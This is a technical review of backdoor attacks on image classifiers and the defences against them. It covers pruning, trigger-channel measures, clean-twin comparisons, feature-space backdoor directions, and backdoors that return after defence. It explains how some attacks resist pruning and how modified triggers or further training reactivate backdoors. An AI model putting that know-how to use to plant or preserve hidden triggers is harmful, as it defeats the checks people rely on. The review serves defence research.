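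This method comes closer to measuring specialisation than CLP does, because it selects filters with large weights that also matter little to clean images. Large weights are still a side effect of the backdoor, and the correlation was weaker in networks that had less weight decay or had not finished training. A large norm also need not mean that the channel has a strong effect, because ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation after each convolution. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles the standard deviation that this step divides by, so the output stays the same. CLP's score accounts for this, but a filter's norm does not.

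### Contrasting clean and triggered features

A defender who can reconstruct the trigger can measure channels' responses to it more directly. In *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) add a reconstructed trigger to clean images, then compare features between pairs of clean images and between clean and triggered images. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network to bring the features of matching pairs closer together and push those of mismatched pairs apart. They then remove the batch-normalisation channels whose responses differ most between the two kinds of pair.

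Wang and colleagues had already pruned channels by their response to a reconstructed trigger. Contrastive Neuron Pruning adds a training step that separates clean from triggered features before choosing which channels to prune. It also relies less on labelled images, because forming the training pairs requires knowing only which images carry the trigger. It removes about 1% of the network's neurons.

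This method measures selectivity for the trigger, much as TAC does, so it doesn't depend on large weights or mismatched statistics. But a channel can be selective for the trigger without being important to the backdoor, and the contrastive training may increase the differences that the method measures. The reconstructed trigger may also activate the wrong channels, as it did in Wang and colleagues' Trojan network.

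## Backdoors that share channels with normal classification

Pruning can remove a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images only if some channels matter much more to the backdoor than to those images. Fine-Pruning (2018) trained networks to have no such channels, but that doesn't show how often sharing arises when nobody aims for it. A backdoor is shared if it uses channels that normal classification also needs. A backdoor spread over many channels isn't necessarily shared, because all of those channels could serve only the trigger. Both sharing and spreading can defeat a pruning method, but only sharing is evidence against the idea that the two tasks use different parts of the network.

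### Twelve attacks on ResNet-18

The broadest evidence comes from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, a 2025 paper by most of the team that developed BAN. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 12 existing attacks, usually poisoning 5% of the training set. They then applied four pruning and five fine-tuning defences.

They also calculated the TAC of each of the 512 channels in the layer before the classifier. Values were much higher in the backdoored networks than in a clean one, and a few channels stood out from the rest. For ten of the attacks, they tried a range of cutoffs, each time removing every channel whose TAC exceeded the cutoff. For each attack, at least one cutoff gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

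A defender without the trigger couldn't use this procedure, but it gives a single dissociation for ten different attacks. It also shows that a defence can fail on a backdoor even when there is a suitable set of channels to remove. FT-SAM fine-tunes all the weights, but in networks with ten of the attacks, it similarly changed a few of the 512 channels far more than the others.

The pruning defences, which don't have the trigger, gave much more varied results. The table shows attack success for six of the attacks.

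| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| BadNets | 100.0% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| Label-consistent | 100.0% | 93.6% | 24.4% | 0.4% | 33.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% |

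WaNet's warp is hard for a person to see, yet all four methods reduced its success rate to below 5%. The researchers conjecture that a trigger that changes pixels so little needs especially influential features inside the network. This fits Tajalli and colleagues' finding that TAC was higher for WaNet than for BadNets. The 2025 paper also used a feature mask like BAN's and found more prominent backdoor features for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack than for Adaptive-Blend or Narcissus.

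WaNet is harder to prune from some networks than from others. In an InceptionNeXt network (a newer convolutional architecture) trained on 200 ImageNet classes, CLP left WaNet's attack success rate at 99.8%, while FT-SAM reduced it to 0.7%. CLP's best cutoff varies between architectures, so CLP may have failed because it missed the backdoor's channels, not because normal classification also uses them.

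Fine-tuning was generally more effective than pruning. FT-SAM left no attack with a success rate above 24%, while Fine-Pruning left seven of the 12 above 70%. The researchers suggest this is because pruning alters only a few channels, while fine-tuning can adjust all of them. Fine-tuning could also weaken the weights that respond to the trigger within a shared channel without removing the channel. But fine-tuning would also do better if the backdoor had its own channels and pruning removed the wrong ones, so the difference is not strong evidence of sharing.

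At a 5% poisoning rate, Grond, the spread-out backdoor from the same paper, still had a success rate above 85% after each of the four pruning methods.

### Clean labels and target-class features

Three of the four pruning methods left the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, above 94%. ANP, the fourth, roughly halved it but also lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 89.8%. Narcissus may have survived pruning because its trigger, according to the researchers, exploits features of the target class. They speculate that this property made another trigger in their experiments effective, but they don't use it to explain why Narcissus survived.

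Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the trigger contains patterns that resemble parts of a wing. The network could then use its existing airplane channels to detect the trigger. Fine-Pruning would keep these channels because clean airplanes activate them. CLP might keep them because they don't need unusually large weights, and ANP and RNP might keep them because the network needs them to classify real airplanes. This would explain the results for Narcissus, but the comparison didn't test whether its trigger uses such channels.

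A more direct test would remove the channels with the highest TAC and measure accuracy on the target class separately. From the paper's TAC experiments, the researchers concluded that pruning the prominent channels could mitigate all the existing attacks, which is hard to reconcile with extensive sharing. If those attacks include Narcissus, the defences failed against it mainly because they couldn't identify its channels.

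One experiment varied the trigger's resemblance to the target class by using a small photograph of a car as the trigger and either "automobile" or "airplane" as the target. With clean labels, pruning with CLP reduced attack success from 74.6% to 70.7% for the automobile target and from 94.4% to 93.5% for the airplane target. Resemblance gave the backdoor no clear advantage, but the researchers had built these networks to resist pruning, which could have hidden any difference.

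Clean labels alone don't explain the results for Narcissus either. The label-consistent attack also leaves the labels unchanged, but CLP reduced its success rate to 0.4%. According to *Temporal Poisoning*, this attack makes the original objects harder to classify, so the network relies on the trigger instead. That should encourage the network to use separate channels for the trigger. Adaptive-Blend survived three pruning methods with a faint cartoon image as its trigger, so a backdoor can resist pruning without a trigger taken from the target class. RNP removed it, but clean accuracy fell by 14 points.

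An earlier paper, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020), tested nine kinds of backdoor and counted a defence as successful if it reduced the attack's success rate to below 20%. Fine-Pruning succeeded only against the clean-label attack, which used a fixed noise pattern on handwritten digits. It reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 14.7%.

Veldanda and Garg also found that ordinary training settings can affect whether channels are shared. They retrained the sunglasses backdoor from the original Fine-Pruning experiments with different settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. In some of the resulting networks, clean images activated the trigger channels too, and Fine-Pruning failed. In their main comparison, Fine-Pruning reduced a sunglasses backdoor's success rate only from 100.0% to 96.0%. This shows that sharing can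 happen without a special trigger, but it doesn't show that sharing is common, because they were searching for settings that would break the defence's assumption.

The two tasks may also share channels to varying degrees. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* that networks tend to use every available feature, so both the trigger and the ordinary content of a poisoned image contribute to its label. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that a backdoor based on natural image features survived Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, but the paper wrongly describes Fine-Pruning as removing the most active channels.

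### When one neuron is not enough

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, introduced Artificial Brain Stimulation, a detector that tests whether activating one neuron is enough to produce the attacker's label. The detector first runs the network on a clean image. It then varies the activation of one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their original values, and records the score of each class. For neuron n and class t, it calculates

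rise(n, t) = min over images x of other classes of [highest score for t while n varies − original score for t]

Because ABS takes the minimum across images, a neuron has a large rise for a class only if it raises that class's score substantially on every image. ABS ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest rises across classes. Suppose a neuron raises the airplane score by 9, 7 and 8 on three images, and the ship score by 2 on each. Its rises are 7 for "airplane" and 2 for "ship", and if no other class has a rise above 2, the gap is 5. A neuron that represents a feature common to airplanes and ships would have a smaller gap.

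A neuron that detects a distinctive ordinary feature could also have a large gap. For each top-ranked neuron, ABS therefore tries to construct an input pattern that activates it. It reports a backdoor if adding a pattern to clean images consistently changes their labels to the same class.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, with one image per class. ABS detected at least 90% of the backdoored networks for every combination of dataset and architecture. They report that stimulating a single neuron was enough to reveal the backdoor in all the networks they studied. This is evidence that activating one neuron can be sufficient to produce the backdoor's effect, which most pruning experiments don't test. It doesn't show that the neuron serves only the backdoor, because ABS doesn't measure the effect of removing the neuron.

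They also built networks designed to spread the backdoor across several neurons. ABS still detected the backdoors, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. For most of these networks, clean accuracy fell as the constraint on the neurons tightened.

Veldanda and Garg found a case in which ABS failed. Their backdoor worked only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square, and it succeeded on 99.9% of such images. A simple example shows why this is difficult for ABS. Suppose a later channel has the output

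max(0, a + b − 10)

where a is the activation of a neuron that detects the triangle and b is that of a neuron that detects the square. Each rises from 0 to 8 when its shape is present. Both shapes together give an output of 6, while either alone gives 0. ABS could activate the later channel by raising a above 10 while b stays at 0. But if no input can raise a above 8, ABS can't construct a pattern that confirms the backdoor through that neuron.

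The available ABS program worked only on CIFAR-10 and one architecture, so Veldanda and Garg could test it on just this attack. Liu and colleagues had also excluded combinations of triggers from their method's scope. The failure therefore shows a limit of searching one neuron at a time, not that ABS is generally unreliable. It also doesn't show that the backdoor shared channels with normal classification, since the triangle and square detectors could both be useless for clean images. Fine-Pruning left this backdoor at 99.6%, but that could mean that it shared channels with normal classification or that its channels were not among the least active.

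ABS also relies on the points where ReLU switches on or off. Spiking networks have no such points, and *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ABS produces many false positives on them.

### A clean-label backdoor in spiking networks

The spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) classify recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger changes when the events occur but not how many occur at each pixel. The study used a convolutional network and a transformer for each of three datasets. Pruning the least active neurons didn't reliably remove the backdoor.

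The study also tested whether the triggers already resembled the target class before poisoning. In a convolutional network trained only on clean recordings of handwritten digits, the three versions of the trigger produced the target label at most 1.2% of the time. After poisoning, the strongest version produced it every time. The network must therefore have learned the association, which makes this a clearer test of clean-label poisoning than Narcissus.

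The researchers attribute the backdoor's survival to neurons it shares with normal classification. They expect this sharing because a clean-label attack never changes the weights directly. But BadNets also changes only the training data, and it often produces separate trigger channels. The sharing might have arisen because the spiking networks trained on clean data for between 5 and 54 epochs before they saw any poisoned recordings, so they could have adapted existing neurons to the trigger. The researchers didn't compare this with training on clean and poisoned data together from the start.

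The researchers also found that the trigger's effect was still distinguishable in the layer they pruned. They applied Spectral Signatures, which looks for poisoned examples along the main direction of variation in a class's features. For the two stronger triggers in the convolutional digit network, this method detected every poisoned recording with a 1% false-positive rate. Pruning the least active neurons in that layer did not change attack success. Triggered recordings could therefore produce a distinctive combination of activations without using neurons that are barely active on clean data.

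These results don't transfer directly to ordinary convolutional networks. Spiking neurons accumulate input over time, so the timing of events can affect them even when the total input stays the same. The study also omitted the fine-tuning stage of Fine-Pruning and pruned only the penultimate layer, where normal classification and the backdoor have probably merged.

### Comparing a defence with a clean twin

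Pruning may damage even a network that has no backdoor, so a fall in clean accuracy after pruning does not by itself show that the backdoor shares channels with normal classification. *TARE* (2026) measured this damage using "never-poisoned twins". Each twin had the same architecture, training schedule and random seed as the backdoored network, but its training data contained at most ten poisoned images. The researchers accepted a twin only if attack success was below 5%.

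They applied the same defence to both networks and called the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container. The reported cost of the defence is then

loss in poisoned network = loss in twin + additional loss in poisoned network

The following figures are for ANP on BadNets, averaged over 11 pairs of ResNet-18-variant networks trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network's accuracies are calculated from the twin's accuracy and the differences Xu and colleagues report.

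| Network | Accuracy before ANP | Accuracy after ANP | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 85.15% | 6.50 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 91.22% | 2.49 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 6.07 | 4.01 |

More than a third of the apparent loss from ANP therefore also occurred in networks without a backdoor. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.39 to 4.60 points for the twin's loss and 1.69 to 6.32 points for the additional loss. For twins matched to seven different attacks, the average loss from ANP ranged from 1.4 to 4.7 points.

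The additional 4.01 points don't measure sharing either. The poisoned network started with lower accuracy, and Xu and colleagues show that a difference in starting accuracy can by itself change the result in either direction. BackdoorBench, whose software they used, also chooses ANP's pruning threshold based on attack success on the test set. This rule may prune a twin less, because a twin has no backdoor to remove.

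When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using attack success, the loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points for the BadNets twin and from 1.78 to 6.79 points for the WaNet twin. A real defender doesn't know the attack success rate, so the benchmark's rule makes ANP look less harmful to a clean network than it would be in practice.

These results weaken one argument that backdoors share channels with normal classification. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points in the Narcissus network from the 2025 comparison, but that loss is within the range of average losses for the twins, so it isn't evidence that Narcissus uses normal channels. The 3.5-point loss that Wu and Wang measured on BadNets could also have come partly or entirely from general damage.

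Subtracting 2.49 points from earlier results would not correct them. Five of the six losses that Wu and Wang reported were smaller than that. The right amount to subtract also depends on how the network was trained and how the defence was configured, so each experiment needs its own twins for comparison.

A defense can also seem harmless when it isn't. Fine-Pruning raised the accuracy of the poisoned BadNets networks by about 0.2 points but lowered their twins' accuracy by 1.05 points. Its fine-tuning step probably recovered some of the accuracy that the poisoned networks had lacked at the start, which hid the damage from pruning.

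This problem is larger for WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack in BackdoorBench. The benchmark trains these networks for 100 epochs but schedules the first cut in the learning rate too late to take effect. Their accuracy is therefore unusually low, and any further training tends to improve it. Under the original schedule, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by 1.84 points on average. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

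The correction also affects Lin and colleagues' defence, which is based on unlearning weight changes. They reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after the defence. In the WaNet experiment, Xu and colleagues found that the defence raised the twin's accuracy by 1.11 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points under the corrected one. The reported gain is therefore not evidence that the defence removed only trigger channels.

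Making an exact twin requires knowing which training images were poisoned. An evaluator without this information can use an independently trained clean network instead, which works well for defences with stable results, such as fine-tuning. ANP's results vary much more between runs. A single substitute gave an average error of at least 1.6 points, so measuring ANP's tare requires several clean networks.

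## Backdoors as directions in feature space, and what survives removal

When pruning a backdoor also lowers clean accuracy, the backdoor and normal classification may share channels but still be separable. A layer can represent a trigger as a particular combination of channels, which pruning whole channels cannot isolate.

### A trigger without a channel of its own

Suppose channels A and B both respond to fur, and a later layer recognises dogs from the sum of their activations. On clean images, A and B are always equal. The trigger raises A by 2 and lowers B by 2.

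| Image | A and B, clean | A and B, triggered | Sum, clean and triggered | A − B, clean | A − B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 8 | 10, 6 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Neither channel alone is enough to detect the trigger. If A is 8, the image could be triggered, or it could be clean and very furry. But a later channel that computes max(0, A − B − 2) outputs 0 on every clean image and 2 on every triggered one, so it can pass on evidence for the target class.

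The lesion test classifies both A and B as shared channels. Switching off A disables the backdoor, but it also halves the sum that the network uses to recognise dogs. Switching off B is worse, because A − B − 2 is then positive for every clean image and the detector is always active. Replacing both activations with their average removes the backdoor and leaves the sum unchanged. The triggered pair (8, 4) becomes (6, 6), the same pair that the clean image produced. Averaging removes the part of the features along the direction (1, −1) and preserves the fur signal, which lies along (1, 1).

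Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define the backdoor direction of a layer as

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

where μ_clean is the mean feature vector of clean images that the network classifies correctly, and μ_trig is the mean for the same images with the trigger. In the example, the means are (6, 6) and (8, 4). Their difference is (2, −2), and dividing it by its length of 2.83 gives (0.71, −0.71). Before this division, each entry of the difference is a channel's signed TAC. If only one channel responds to the trigger, d points along that channel's axis, so a single trigger channel is a special case of a backdoor direction.

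Abad and colleagues tested the direction d in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor by moving the penultimate features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it, without adding the trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. A shift along d is therefore enough to produce the attacker's label.

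This doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. The final layer is linear, so moving far enough along any direction that raises the "airplane" score more than the other classes' scores produces that label. The direction from the average image to the average real airplane may be one of these. Measuring the angle between it and d would help show whether the trigger still has a separate direction at this depth.

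### Estimating the shift from clean images

A defender without the trigger cannot calculate d. Iwahana and colleagues estimate the trigger's effect on the penultimate features by finding the smallest shift that would make the network assign every clean image to one class. For class k, they solve

min over s of ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (φ(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image x_i

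Here φ(x_i) is the vector of the image's penultimate features, and w_k is the vector of the final layer's weights for class k. Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j after the shift, ignoring the final layer's biases. For each j, only the image furthest from meeting the constraint matters, so a problem with ten classes has nine constraints, however many images the defender has.

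Suppose there are two classes and two features, and w_airplane − w_dog is (3, 4). On the most difficult image, "airplane" scores 10 points below "dog". The smallest shift that closes the gap is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

The method assumes that because a trigger changes the image only slightly, it also makes only a small change to the features, though one large enough to produce the attacker's label. The high TAC that Tajalli and colleagues measured for WaNet makes it doubtful that the feature change is small. Even so, Iwahana and colleagues found that the estimated shift correlated strongly with true TAC in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

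The solution is always a combination of the weight differences w_k − w_j, so with ten classes it lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions within the 512-dimensional feature space. Changes outside that subspace don't affect which class scores highest, so the solution can leave them out. A close match with TAC therefore suggests that, by this layer, the network has largely converted the trigger into evidence for the target class. The match doesn't show whether real airplanes produce the same evidence.

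Iwahana and colleagues look for the target class by calculating the length of the shift for every class. They expect the target class to have an unusually short shift, because training on poisoned images moves its decision boundary closer to the clean images. They express each length as a number of standard deviations from the mean and flag any class whose value falls below a threshold.

| Dataset | Lowest score, clean network | Lowest score, six backdoored networks | Threshold |
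|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
| German traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

The target class had the lowest score in all 18 backdoored networks. But there was only one clean network per dataset, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms. The threshold also has to depend on the number of classes. With ten classes, no score can be below −3, so a threshold of −3.5 would never detect anything on CIFAR-10.

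The last step fine-tunes the network to give clean images their correct labels both with and without the shift s_p of the flagged class:

min over θ of the mean of { L(Wφ(x_i) + b, y_i) + β · L(W(φ(x_i) + s_p) + b, y_i) }

W and b are the final layer's weights and biases, y_i is the correct label, θ contains all the network's weights, and β sets the importance of the second term. Iwahana and colleagues also tried using the estimate to choose which channels to prune, at the same 20% rate they used for Fine-Pruning. The table gives average attack success over six attacks, followed by clean accuracy.

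| Dataset | No defence | Pruning | Pruning, then ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning against the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 93.7% | 46.0%, 90.7% | 47.9%, 93.5% | 2.4%, 92.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.0%, 94.2% | 35.0%, 93.9% | 58.7%, 94.8% | 2.4%, 93.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8%, 62.2% | 16.8%, 58.4% | 0.2%, 58.9% | 0.4%, 58.9% |

The same estimate worked much better as a direction to train against than as a ranking of channels to prune, except on Tiny ImageNet, where pruning followed by fine-tuning worked equally well. This may be because pruning can silence a channel that the trigger excites but cannot restore one that the trigger suppresses, like channel B in the example. Training against the shift can correct for both.

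The results are weaker evidence that TAC must be estimated accurately. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step, average attack success still fell to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on Tiny ImageNet, although clean accuracy was lower. They suggest this worked because the random choice was sometimes the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, that would happen in only about one step in 200, so training against shifts in general may account for much of the effect. FT-SAM, which estimates nothing about the trigger, reduced average attack success to 2.0% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 34.1% on the traffic signs.

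### How well defences find the channels with high TAC

Iwahana and colleagues also ranked the penultimate channels by true TAC and measured how many of the top channels each defence had identified. Earlier defences often matched the true ranking poorly. RNP, the most consistent of them, found many of the highest-TAC channels on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but few on Tiny ImageNet. The estimated shift matched the highest-TAC channels well on all three datasets.

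However, finding the right channels didn't guarantee that a method removed the backdoor. RNP left average attack success at 62.7% on CIFAR-10, where it found many of the right channels, and at 11.2% on Tiny ImageNet, where it found few. RNP also prunes earlier layers, which this comparison doesn't cover, so it may have removed the Tiny ImageNet backdoors in those layers. It also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than eight points, so general damage to the network may have contributed to the low attack success.

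### Alternative triggers

If a backdoor is a direction in feature space, changes to the image other than the original trigger might also move the features along it. Abad and colleagues call these changes alternative triggers, and they used small ones that differed for each image. They measured how often the original and alternative triggers produced the target label before and after two defences, BAN's fine-tuning and NAD, which uses a clean network as a teacher. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the original trigger first in each cell.

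| Attack | No defence | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3%, 99.8% | 11.7%, 80.9% | 8.9%, 63.4% |
| Blend | 84.0%, 99.5% | 9.4%, 87.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% |
| WaNet | 60.3%, 100.0% | 8.6%, 82.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 88.3%, 92.4% | 21.1%, 74.2% | 10.4%, 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences blocked the original trigger but left the backdoor region of feature space intact. But ordinary networks also mislabel adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool them. Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the original triggers, which produced the target label about as often as chance. They don't report how often image-specific changes could produce that label in a clean network.

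Changes aimed at the target label without using the backdoor direction d also succeeded on 97% to 99% of images in the undefended BadNets, Blend and WaNet networks, so the direction was not needed for a high success rate. The features of successful alternative triggers can be expected to lie along d, because the search favoured such features and because the features of any image that the network labels "airplane" have probably moved in that direction by the last layer.

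Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the original trigger and their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success to near chance, except for the input-aware attack, but the alternative triggers often remained effective. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers was even less effective, and they still succeeded on 96% to 99% of images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The team attributes this to a backdoor region too broad for fine-tuning to cover, but ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples could produce the same result.

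It is therefore unclear how much of the backdoor region survived. A more direct test would move clean features along the original d in the repaired network and in a clean one. If the target probability rose much sooner in the repaired network, that would be evidence that the region survived.

Abad and colleagues also made small changes to images that were meant to cause any error, whatever the wrong class. In the backdoored ResNet-18 networks, the target class was among the least common wrong answers. This is compatible with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the target class needed the shortest shift, because a class can be the easiest to reach with a common shift without being the nearest class to most images. Iwahana and colleagues' shift acts on features and has to work for every image at once, while Abad and colleagues' changes act on pixels and only have to move one image across its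 nearest boundary.

### Backdoors that return

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor's internal response remains after a defence. They selected the channels with high TAC in the backdoored network and recorded their activations on triggered images. They then compared these activations with those of the same channels in the defended network and in a clean one. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

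mean over layers of [S(defended) − S(clean)] / [1 − S(clean)]

where S is a network's similarity to the backdoored one, with a maximum of 1. The coefficient is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. If S is 0.8 for the defended network and 0.3 for the clean one in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

The coefficient often stayed high after attack success had fallen almost to zero. It was especially high for FST, which resets the final classification layer during fine-tuning and reduced average attack success to 2.4%. This suggests a network can lose the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label while its earlier channels still respond to the trigger.

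However, the coefficient probably overstates what remains of the backdoor. A defended network starts from the backdoored network's weights, while a clean network is trained separately, so the defended one should be more similar to the backdoored network in almost any channel. The triggered images also contain ordinary objects, and the channels may respond to those. Calculating the coefficient for channels with low TAC would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to the trigger.

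Zhu and colleagues also found that small changes to the original trigger could make it work again. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average attack success over seven attacks and six defences was about 17% with the original trigger and 94% with the modified one. Unlike Abad and colleagues, they ran the same test on clean networks.

| Network and dataset | Clean networks | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|
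| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require a backdoor. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained. Modified triggers also tended to work better on networks with a higher existence coefficient, which would be hard to explain if the coefficient measured only common ancestry. All six defences retrain the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning would leave less of the backdoor behind.

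*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) tested for remnants of backdoors by training the networks further instead of modifying the triggers. Networks that had seemed free of their backdoors regained them within a few epochs. The argument is that so little training could not plant a backdoor in a clean network, so the defence must have left backdoor features in place.

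A backdoor can even return during fine-tuning on clean images. When Iwahana and colleagues used their estimated shift to prune a BadNets network for German traffic signs, attack success fell to 0.3%, but after ordinary fine-tuning it was 98.8%. In this case the original trigger worked again, so adversarial examples cannot explain the result. The remaining channels must have retained enough of the backdoor for fine-tuning to restore it, perhaps by strengthening signals that pruning had weakened. A low attack success rate immediately after pruning therefore does not show that the removed channels contained the whole backdoor.

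### Directions in vision transformers

The clearest evidence that removing a direction removes a backdoor comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, whose running total is called the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used the known trigger to calculate the average difference between triggered and clean activations. They then removed this direction from the weights that write to the residual stream:

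W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1. This is the same operation as the averaging in the example with channels A and B, and it prevents these weights from writing anything along r.

Removing the direction from the weights of 33 networks reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was Blend on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images produced the target label 93.7% of the time, so the direction was also close to sufficient for the backdoor behavior. After the removal, however, the networks classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this shortfall to the trigger distorting the image.

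Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the backdoor direction with the changes that adversarial examples cause inside the network. On CIFAR-100, the changes from examples that reached the target class resembled the backdoor direction in the middle layers for WaNet and BppAttack, but only in the final layers for BadNets. They attribute the BadNets resemblance mostly to the target label itself. That explanation supports the doubt about the alternative triggers, because Abad and colleagues measured alignment just before the classifier.

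The method doesn't transfer directly to convolutional networks. All the layers of these transformers write to the same residual stream, so one direction can have the same meaning throughout the network. In a plain convolutional network such as VGG, each layer has its own channels, so a direction in one layer doesn't correspond to the same direction in the next. ResNets also add each block's output to a running total, but they change the number of channels between stages, so no single direction applies throughout the network.

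Searching for individual trigger channels makes less sense in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Karayalçin and colleagues note that features in the residual stream don't necessarily correspond to single units, and that defences designed for convolutional networks work much less well on vision transformers. In a convolutional network, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes individual channels more meaningful, but the network can still use mixtures of them.

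### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, looked for a direction in the weights instead of the activations. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Starting from a backdoored model with weights θ_b, they trained it further on triggered images with the attacker's label, which gave new weights θ_b+t. They then moved the original weights the opposite way:

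θ_repaired = θ_b − α(θ_b+t − θ_b)

where α sets the size of the step. With the real trigger and 2,000 training images, this reduced attack success from at least 91% to at most 2% for three attacks on three datasets. The models kept between 95% and 99% of their clean accuracy.

The weight difference also worked on other models with the same trigger. Subtracting a difference calculated on ImageNet from a scene-recognition model cut BadNets' success rate from 91.2% to 1.0%, even though the second model had a different target label, so the difference must contain more than a connection to one class. When the defender had to reconstruct the trigger, the method still reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to below 1% in the smaller of two CLIP models. It could not be applied to BadCLIP because the reconstruction method failed to detect its trigger.

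Unlike the residual-stream method, this one also worked on a convolutional network. Abdelraheem and colleagues applied it to a ConvNeXt pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. Attack success fell from over 99% to at most 5.1%, but clean accuracy also fell by 1.7 to 9.5 points. They cite earlier findings that tasks become easier to separate in weight space as models and training sets grow, so the result may not carry over to a small ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the kind of network used in most of the channel experiments. The result also doesn't show that the ConvNeXt had trigger channels, because the subtraction can change every weight, including different weights within a channel that normal classification and the trigger share.
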